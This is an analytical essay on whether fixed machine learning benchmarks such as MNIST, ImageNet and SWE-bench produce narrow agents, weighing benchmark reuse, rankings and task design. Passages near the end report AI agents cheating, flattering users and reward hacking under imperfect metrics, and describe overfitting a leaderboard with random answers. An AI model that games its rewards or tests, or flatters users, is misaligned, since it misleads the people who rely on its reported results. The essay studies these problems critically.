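# Problem definition versus method in machine learning: do well-specified benchmark tasks produce narrow agents?

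## Problems, methods and three meanings of "narrow"

Machine learning programs improve by fitting themselves to examples or experience instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In most machine learning research, somebody fixes a task and a way of scoring it, and many groups then compete to find the method with the best score. Much of the field's progress came about this way. Critics object that this approach leaves the choice and definition of problems to habit, and that it produces "narrow" agents, which are good at what somebody specified and weak elsewhere. An agent is a program that acts step by step towards a goal, such as a chess player or a language model that edits files. Whether the critics are right depends heavily on what they mean by "problem" and "narrow", and people use both words loosely.

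### Problem and method

A problem, or task, is what a system has to do, defined by the inputs it gets, the actions open to it and what counts as success. A method is a way of finding a solution, such as a network design, a training procedure or a search algorithm. For example, the task in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits released in 1998, is to name the digit. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept a list on his website of how well different methods did on this same task. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces the list as it stood in February 1999. A simple linear classifier got 12.0% of the test digits wrong, a method that looks up the most similar known images got 5.0% wrong, and the best neural network got 0.7% wrong.

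MNIST is a well-specified task, meaning that its makers fixed the inputs, the permitted actions and the measure of success before anyone started work. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) treats a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from French sentences to English ones or from photographs to captions. One can define the mapping by a description ("translate this sentence"), which relies on an understanding of translation that the description does not supply. One can also define it by a dataset, a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_m, y_m)$ that match inputs with correct outputs. In practice the dataset tends to serve as the definition, because a computer can be trained and scored on it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that researchers often build these datasets from whatever data they can easily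 get.

When a dataset replaces the description of a task, the task loses whatever the description covers but the dataset's input-output pairs do not. Schlangen gives the example of a dataset of photographs of giraffes with accurate captions, which defines only giraffe captioning, a much smaller task than image captioning. Datasets can also allow shortcuts, ways to score well without doing the intended task, and these are harder to spot than gaps in coverage. In visual question answering, a program answers questions about a picture. Soon after the first large dataset for this task appeared in 2015, researchers found that programs with no access to the pictures could perform competitively, because the wording of the questions gave enough clues to the answers.

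The scoring rule can distort the task too. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, gives each image one label, though about a fifth of the images plausibly deserve several. To compensate, the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the label was among a program's five guesses. In an example from *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a picture is labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign count as wrong, even if the picture shows a dog on a street. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures.

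### Held-out tests and rewards

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The classic kind splits its dataset in two. Anyone may do anything with the training data. The held-out test data serve only for scoring, because a program that had memorised every test digit would get a perfect mark and might still fail on the next digit it met. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For a model $f$ and $n$ test pairs, the score is an average,

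$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is, in the simplest case, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What people want to know is the expected error on fresh examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average is a fair estimate of it: the model must be independent of the test data, the test items must be independent draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them. Even then the estimate covers only fresh examples from that same source. Language models put the first condition under strain, since they train on huge crawls of the internet. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that evaluators can no longer know or control what a model saw beforehand.

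In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from a list of right answers. It acts in an environment, which can be simulated or real. In the standard model, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. For example, an agent in state 65 might take action 2 and receive a reward of 7 units, without being told whether another action would have been better in the long run. Training looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Simulated environments vary a lot in how faithful they are. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, notes that software can reproduce chess or Go completely, whereas a simulated house only approximates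 a house.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step and not on the history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what the task is from the question of how a reward conveys it. One of its examples can be illustrated with a robot that patrols two rooms in turn, whose owner wants it to check the window in at least one of them. Three behaviours are acceptable (check both, only the first, only the second) and one is not. If all three acceptable behaviours must earn the same top reward, skipping the check cannot reduce the reward in either room, so a robot that skips both also earns the top reward. The owner can avoid this with a reward that ranks the three above the fourth but does not treat them as equal. But the paper proves that, for each of the three definitions of a task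 it studies, there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express.

For language models, the reward typically comes from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a human grader. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe a spreadsheet clone as a typical environment. The clone might support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region. A grader would compare that table with a reference solution.

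### From a wish to a benchmark item

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark built from real software projects, including Pylint, an open-source tool that checks Python code. Turning the wish to keep Pylint healthy into a benchmark item takes several steps, and each leaves something out.

First, the task reduces keeping software healthy over many years to making a single repair. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for long-term maintenance, cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. It argues that skill at maintenance becomes visible only as requirements change and earlier decisions start to help or hurt. A single-repair task leaves out these changes and later effects. It also leaves out the work of noticing that something is wrong and deciding that it matters, because a user has already reported the problem.

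Someone also has to choose which repairs become benchmark tasks. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They also required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 items, about one in forty. These criteria excluded repairs that came without a test and every report to which the right response was to change nothing.

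A model gets the text of the report and a snapshot of the code from before the repair. In one Pylint item, the report describes a component that draws diagrams of programs but ignores type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. A human contributor could ask the reporter what the diagram should look like, but a model taking the benchmark cannot. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a later benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, partly attributes faulty items to the way reports and tests are taken from their original setting. People wrote them for one another, often in the middle of long discussions, and they do not always match once extracted.

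Hidden tests then replace the judgment of the maintainers, the people who run the project. Some tests check the repair and others check that nothing else broke. Readability and fit with the project's conventions no longer count. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the original human repairs when they saw them afresh. However, the agents had one attempt each with no chance to revise, and the newest of them dated from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do.

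Hidden tests can also add unstated requirements. The tests for the Pylint item require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the report, so a correct repair under any other name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 items, from a vetted set of 500, that OpenAI selected because one of its models did not reliably solve them. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 items. Because of how the items were selected, that percentage does not apply to the whole set.

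Finally, the results are reduced to one percentage. Every item starts from a clean copy of the code, so a careless repair never makes later items harder. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) restores that effect by giving agents a series of connected changes to make to the same project. Across 12 models, overall scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to 38.03% on the connected ones.

### From speech recognition to language-model agents

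The habit of competing on a fixed task took hold in speech recognition. By the mid-1980s, funders were wary of artificial intelligence because it had promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US military, responded by proposing stricter evaluation and had a government standards institute prepare shared speech data. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) lists accurate recognition of continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary as one of the agency's targets. Researchers at first objected to two evaluations a year, but eventually ran their own every hour. Computer vision had its turning point in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 10% on ImageNet, a task with 1,000 categories, of which 118 were breeds of dog. Reinforcement learning researchers settled on games, including Atari titles,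 StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go. They generally trained a separate agent for each game, and a program that beat champions at Go could do nothing else.

Language models broke with this. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, which needs no human labelling. Hardt writes that people can then prompt them to attempt pretty much any task. A second stage of training uses reinforcement learning, and Barber and Denain date the current wave of it from OpenAI's o1 model, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since added office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer databases. The agents of 2026 can attempt a far wider range of tasks than the systems that the criticism first described. Part of that range comes from laboratories specifying more tasks, which typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to estimates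 that Barber and Denain gathered in the industry. An agent trained this way could handle a very wide range of tasks and still be unable to do one that nobody had prepared for it.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A system is narrow in range if it can do only a few kinds of task. It is narrow in learning if it cannot pick up an unfamiliar task from little experience. It is dependent on specification if it is reliable only when somebody else has defined the task and its measure of success. The Go programs of the 2010s had all three faults, so one word was enough to describe them. But a system can have one fault without the others, and evidence about one settles little about the other two. The following sections therefore sort the evidence by these three meanings.

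A warehouse robot that handles only parcels would be narrow in range alone if it could learn an unfamiliar packing job in two or three tries and, when told to "sort out bay four", work out what the staff would want and ask when it could not tell. An office program with a vast but fixed set of skills would be narrow in learning alone if it could draft contracts, repair code, plan journeys and deal sensibly with vague requests, but played the hundredth round of a newly invented card game as badly as the first.

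*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to a pure case of dependence on specification. The researchers applied the accepted repair to 200 SWE-bench items and then gave agents the outdated reports, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Across five models in four harnesses (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions), the agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the fault first did not help. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases with no special instruction and in 47.5% with that one. When the instruction added that doing nothing was acceptable, the figure rose to 88.5%. More reasoning time made no significant difference.

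These are general-purpose models, and the experiment did not require them to learn an unfamiliar kind of task, so a limited range of abilities does not explain their failure. They did much better when an instruction spelled out what success could look like. But some of the failure is misjudgement. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran a version in which the earlier repair was wrong and the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these cases, and the same instruction raised this to 93.6%.

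## The case for fixed tasks and better methods

Organising research as a competition between methods on a fixed task can serve a field well even if the systems it produces are narrow. Defenders of this approach say it made progress easy to check and produced methods that later worked on problems nobody had in mind at the start.

### The common task framework

The statistician David Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework, a name he took from the linguist Mark Liberman. It needs public training data, competitors who try to build the best prediction rule from those data, and an impartial scorer that automatically tests each rule on data the competitors cannot see. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million for the best predictions of its customers' film ratings.

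The benchmarking framework grew out of distrust of machine translation research. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American work in the field and judged that it rewarded impressive theories over working translations. Funding nearly disappeared for decades. The field recovered once researchers could show measurable progress, starting with a team at IBM that used Canadian government documents in English and French. By the late 1980s DARPA had adopted the framework for translation. Iranmanesh (2026) describes benchmarking as a pragmatic alternative to settling old philosophical debates about the nature of intelligence.

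An impartial score also gives unfashionable ideas a chance. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat "dumb" statistical approaches. Minor improvements also add up. Liberman observed that they are the main reason error rates on a common task tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor. At 10% a year, for example, errors would halve in under seven years.

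Donoho concluded that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially the ones that applied the framework systematically. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he credited AI's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", meaning that researchers share data and code and compete on common challenges. He thinks any field could speed up by doing the same. In structural biology, for example, researchers have competed since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins in a challenge called CASP. Models by John Jumper and Demis Hassabis far outperformed earlier methods there, and Freiesleben and Zezulka call the pair's 2024 Nobel Prize the first for benchmark-driven research.

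However, Donoho's evidence is a correlation. Problems with plentiful data and clear right answers are easy to turn into contests and easy for machines to learn, so researchers might have made good progress on them without contests. Computing power also grew enormously over the same period. Winning a contest does not guarantee that an algorithm will be useful, either. Netflix never put the algorithm that won its contest into service. A better test of the framework is whether a different choice of task would have led researchers to different methods.

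### Rankings that carry over

Hardt's main claim about benchmarks is that their rankings of methods carry over from one dataset to another, but the scores do not. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues provide some of the evidence in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model that had led on ImageNet dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed.

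The drop seems to come from slightly harder photographs. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from a single pool of correctly labelled photographs. On the version using the photographs that human labellers most readily matched to the class, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On the version that imitated the original mix of easy and hard photographs, they scored 11.8 points lower. The choice of photographs changed scores by about as much as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks (the standard image-recognition design of the 2010s) that came after AlexNet.

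Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how scores can shift while the order stays the same. Suppose that each network has a single level of skill $s$, and that the difficulty of the pictures in a test follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then the network's accuracy is

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder pictures raise $\mu$ and lower everyone's accuracy, but the network with the higher $s$ still comes out ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and not as the true explanation. It does suggest when rankings should fail to carry over, namely when two tasks call on different skills and no single number can describe a network.

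These networks had all trained on the original ImageNet or CIFAR-10 data, and the new pictures came from the same sources as the old ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, set up a much harsher comparison. Their dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, but differs in almost everything else. Its classes are nouns unrelated to ImageNet's, such as "cleats" and "batter". Software picked the pictures from a web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. This made many labels wrong, and no human checked them. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from, it was right 97% of the time.

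They then trained nine network designs from scratch on the new data, including AlexNet from 2012 and ConvNeXt from 2022. Because they knew what ranking to expect, they could have unconsciously tuned designs that ranked lower than expected until the ranking matched. To prevent this, they started from each design's ImageNet training settings, gave every design the same tuning budget, and widened the search for settings only if a design failed to train.

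The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracies ran from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided each accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the two sets of results fell along a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. The best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. So if the field had spent the 2010s competing on ImageNot, it would probably have recognised the same advances.

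This is the best evidence that the exact choice of task mattered less than critics suppose, but it has gaps. All nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet, so the experiment could not detect good ideas that researchers dropped because they did badly there. Both tasks also involve sorting web photographs into 1,000 categories. Salaudeen and Hardt note that in earlier work, ImageNet scores correlated strongly with results on smaller and older image datasets, but the rankings did not replicate as cleanly.

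ImageNet and ImageNot led to the same choice of methods, but the networks trained on them were not equally useful. When Salaudeen and Hardt reused the trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, those trained on ImageNet did notably better than those trained on ImageNot.

### Reusing a test set

Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and reused them repeatedly. In a summary of his book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the usual statistical reasoning they should not have worked.

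The arithmetic depends on whether people choose their models before or after seeing scores. Take one model that somebody chose without looking at the test data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its measured error on $n$ test items differs from its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ models fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this total to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

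$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test items, 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.023, so with 95% probability, all 1,000 scores are within about 2.3 percentage points of their true values. Heavy reuse of the test set widens this margin only slightly, as long as nobody uses the scores to develop later models. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million.

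But people do react to the scores, and then the guarantee no longer holds. A competitor who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set would score close to 50%. The competitor could then reverse all the answers in any set that scored below 50%, which would make every set slightly better than chance on this test, and answer each question by majority vote among the sets. The resulting answers would score about 60% on the test, but still 50% on new questions. In the worst case, the error from reacting to scores grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of questions. Here that is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32 points, leaving aside a constant factor.

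Organisers can defend against this by limiting what each score reveals. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the test data. With it, the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the test set's size, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many uses. Without such protection, doubling the test set in the worst case only doubles the number of uses for the same error.

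ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had no such protection, but reusing their test sets still did far less damage than it could have. Recht and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have gained little on new ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a penalty that affected every model equally, but such a penalty would not change the ranking.

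Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, keeps two leaderboards, which makes it possible to check whether competitors overfit to the one they can see. The public leaderboard is visible throughout the competition, and a private one based on different test data decides the result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites an analysis by Roelofs and colleagues in which public rankings predicted private ones remarkably well. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies the competitions with the largest gaps between the two leaderboards, where competitors did overfit to the public one.

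One likely reason for the mild damage is that researchers, unlike the competitor with random answers, mostly try to beat the best published score and ignore the details of attempts that fell short. Recht and colleagues point out that this works a bit like the Ladder. Researchers also try a limited variety of models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that such similarity reduces overfitting.

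Similarity between models also makes rankings more reliable than scores, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can affect which is ahead. Suppose two models are each 75% accurate on 10,000 items. If their mistakes are independent, chance typically moves the gap between their scores by about 0.6 points. If only 5% of the items are ones where exactly one model is right, chance typically moves the gap by about 0.2 points.

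None of this protects a small test set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. For those numbers, the formula gives a margin of about 25 points even if competitors had fixed every entry in advance. If they adjusted entries in response to earlier scores, the worst-case bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

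### General methods from narrow contests

A reliable ranking of methods is of limited interest if the winners work only on the task used to rank them. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives reasons to think that they often work elsewhere. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin.

Sutton's first example is chess, where most researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game. Many were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed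 features such as edges for networks that learn their own. In all four fields, Sutton argues, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. Methods based on search and learning overtake this approach as computing gets cheaper.

Sutton's essay is about methods and does not defend benchmarks, but it fits the case for fixed tasks. The rules of chess stayed the same while the methods changed, so a win by brute-force search counted even though experts disliked it. Winning methods also spread to other tasks, as statistical methods did from speech recognition to the rest of language processing. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first succeeded on translation benchmarks in 2017. Other researchers then adapted it to images, and that version was one of the nine designs in the ImageNot experiment. On this view, a fixed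 task can produce a narrow agent and a general method at the same time. A chess program cannot translate a sentence, but the idea of learning from large amounts of computation also works well for translation.

I do not think the history is entirely flattering to competition, though.

Sutton himself says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, so contests can reward the wrong methods for years, as they did in Go. As computing got cheaper, better methods eventually won, and the fixed task made their advantage clear. Search and learning also need a goal, and many useful jobs lack one as exactly defined as winning at chess. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao gives a similar history and concludes that defining problems deserves more of the effort now that general methods exist.

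### A measure under pressure

Critics of benchmarks often appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and lists gaming of results and misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of benchmarking.

ImageNet eventually stopped being a reliable measure of progress. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' scores under the original labels with their scores under new, more carefully made labels. The two scores were closely correlated among the weaker half of the models, but less so among the better ones, and several models matched the new labels more closely than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a model could improve its score on the original test by reproducing the test's mistakes. But ImageNet had by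 then guided research for most of a decade, and researchers can replace a benchmark when it is no longer useful.

Replacing a fixed benchmark is not always simple. Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which keep adding items that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on these can stall after a few rounds.

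Language models pose a harder problem, because even their rankings can be unreliable. A weaker model can rank higher if its training data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, because adding weak models can reverse the order of two stronger ones. Suppose a model earns a point for each rival it beats on each of three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A leads by 2 points to 1. Two weak models are then added. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they rank below B and above A. B now leads by 7 points to 6.

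ImageNet researchers looked at a score and thought about what to try next, but a reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including cheating. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames cheating, overconfidence and flattery in current AI agents on training with imperfect measures such as user approval and task completion. ImageNet's good record does little to answer this complaint, because it comes from researchers choosing between methods, not algorithms optimising a reward. Acemoglu would keep specified tasks, but he wants simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

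### What a ranking leaves open

Another objection is that a good ranking of methods does not show what any of the systems can do. Hardt's own evidence supports this. Salaudeen and Hardt cite ObjectNet, a test that shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, where standard ImageNet models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching image captions, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on the copy. Such drops matter little for choosing a network design if every design suffers alike, but they matter a great deal for judging whether a network will recognise a chair in a cluttered kitchen.

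Freiesleben and Zezulka express the problem as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. The measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$ support a conclusion $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$, and different conclusions need different assumptions. For example, WeatherBench ranks weather-forecasting models by the accuracy of their predictions. A government that uses the ranking to choose a model also has to assume that the scores reflect the consequences of its decisions, since a missed storm may do far more harm than a slightly wrong temperature. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model did badly at predicting events in young people's lives. Some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable, but to conclude this from the results they would have to rule out other causes, such as too little data or missing information about the families.

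Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this. Salaudeen and Hardt explicitly limit their result to benchmarks as a tool for advancing science and warn against extending it to benchmarks as measures of a model's capabilities. They therefore make a strong case for using fixed tasks to find good methods, but their argument barely addresses whether the resulting agents are narrow. It also assumes that somebody has already found a task worth competing on. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but researchers know how to do it, whereas they have no comparably clear recipe for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier of AI.

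## The case that defining problems is the neglected half

Critics think the field has put too little thought into choosing the tasks it uses to rank methods. Some argue that environments may be too few and too simple to teach an agent much, others that tests of "general" ability may not measure it. Some think methods may now be good enough that choosing tasks is the harder job. Another concern is that companies may be modelling their training tasks on the tests, which would make their systems look more capable than they are.

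### What an environment can teach

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 paper by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, illustrates the complaint about environments with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, which takes 72 stones. Once a program has found this by trial and error, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block black's expansion and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. A program can use the same learning method in both games, but it has far more to learn in the second.

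Leibo and colleagues conclude that the environments an agent adapts to limit how clever it can become. Agents of the time could find their way through virtual mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests borrowed from psychology, all in simulated worlds that people had built by hand. Making agents cleverer this way requires more and more of these worlds, which, like video games, are slow to design. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem". They propose letting agents set challenges for one another, as opponents do in a board game.

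Language models got around much of the bottleneck because they could learn many things from human writing, without anyone building an environment to teach them. Shunyu Yao's April 2025 essay *The Second Half* describes the change. OpenAI first tried to turn the internet and the computer into games for reinforcement learning. Its agents did well at the video game Dota 2 but never came close to general computer use, and skill in one domain did not carry over to another. Yao ran into the same limit in 2019, when he trained an agent built on an early language model to play text adventures. It needed millions of practice steps to improve at a single game and got no better at new ones, which people play far better on their first attempt.

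Yao came to think that the agent lacked a kind of action. It could choose moves like "open chest 3 with key 1", but it could not stop to reason that the dungeon was dangerous, that it needed a weapon and that a locked chest might hold one. Later models can write out such thoughts before they act. Classical theory suggests this should hurt performance, because it adds endless options that change nothing in the world. If one of two boxes holds a million dollars, adding empty boxes makes the money harder to find. Yao admits that he cannot fully explain why thinking helps, but his intuition is that a model trained on enough text has met similar "boxes" before, so thinking lets it apply what it knows to an unfamiliar game.

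The ceiling that Leibo and colleagues describe therefore applies to an agent that starts from nothing, but much less to one that starts with knowledge from elsewhere. The problem problem returned, however, when laboratories added reinforcement learning to their language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). In pre-training, the first stage, laboratories don't have to think hard about which data to use, because they use all of it. In reinforcement learning, they have to choose which environments to build from endless possibilities.

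### What the tests stand for

Raji and colleagues are concerned more with the claims people attach to tasks than with the supply of tasks. They criticize benchmarks that researchers present as measures of a general ability. ImageNet's creators advertised its comprehensive coverage of "the image world", and the creators of GLUE, a collection of language tests, offered it as an evaluation of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that the designers of a real test of such abilities would have chosen its tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability. They found no such theory, only "samples of convenience". They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world, but it has a room for carrots and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

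Benchmarks for computers had a firmer basis. By 1976 the US government was choosing which machines to buy with the help of mock programs that represented the jobs the machines would have to do, such as file management and word processing. The common task framework also began with specific practical jobs, such as transcribing speech. Raji and colleagues accept that use but object to extending the framework to "understanding" in general. Adding tasks does not meet their objection, because a larger set of tasks still does not cover everything. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, think that more varied environments do raise the limit on what agents can learn, but worry about the labour of creating them.

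Raji and colleagues make a good case that a high GLUE score does not establish general language understanding, but they do not show that high-scoring systems lack it. A haphazard collection of tasks can still be informative if a system does well on many tasks its makers never prepared it for.

Yao thinks benchmarks served their purpose while systems were weak, but that good problems are now scarcer than good methods. He says one recipe now works on most specified tasks: pre-train on language, scale up data and computing power, and let the model reason before it acts. It handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and operating a mouse and keyboard. He says a new method designed for one task might raise the score by 5%, while the next general model raises it by 30% without targeting that task. Harder benchmarks are also solved sooner and sooner. Yao thinks the remaining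 work is to decide what to train AI to do and how to measure real progress, which calls for skills closer to a product manager's.

AI had by then beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on the bar exam, but Yao saw little effect on the economy. He calls this the utility problem and traces it to assumptions that most tests share, so he is not asking for harder exams. One assumption is that the agent receives its instructions and then works alone until it finishes. In real customer service, people exchange messages instead of sending one long request and waiting for a complete answer. Another is that test items are independent. A Google engineer gets better at fixing the company's code as she gets to know it, whereas an agent that fixes many bugs in the same code does not. Tests built on these assumptions are poor at detecting two of the three kinds of narrowness, since the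 first makes it hard to see dependence on specification and the second makes it hard to see narrowness in learning.

Sutskever starts from the same gap between impressive scores and modest economic effects. His example is a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second. He suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or that the people who design training environments may take inspiration from the tests because they want good results on release day. He thinks the designers do this inadvertently, and that together with weak generalisation it could explain much of the gap. Patel replies that in that case the human researchers are the real reward hackers, meaning that they pursue a score instead of the goal behind it.

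Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and his interviewer both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate more.

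The analogy is persuasive about test scores, but less so about the effects of training. The second student did well after 100 hours because of some prior ability, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor and does not define. Presumably that ability, not the shortage of practice, helps later. So a score that took 10,000 hours is weaker evidence of general talent than the same score after 100, but that does not mean the extra 9,900 hours made anyone narrower. Sutskever's claim about how companies design environments rests on what he has heard. Barber and Denain, who interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at laboratories and environment suppliers, lend it some support. They describe coding environments in the style of SWE-bench and mention a company that offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

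Yao writes that reinforcement learning finally generalises, while Sutskever says that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because Yao is comparing current models with the agents of 2019, which had to start again with every game, and Sutskever is comparing them with a bright undergraduate. But the difference still matters for what to do next. If Yao is right, better-chosen tasks will produce better systems with roughly the present methods, at least until a new kind of test exposes something those methods cannot do. If Sutskever is right, the method itself still has a serious fault, which better-chosen tasks would mainly make easier to see.

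### Why checkable tasks fall first

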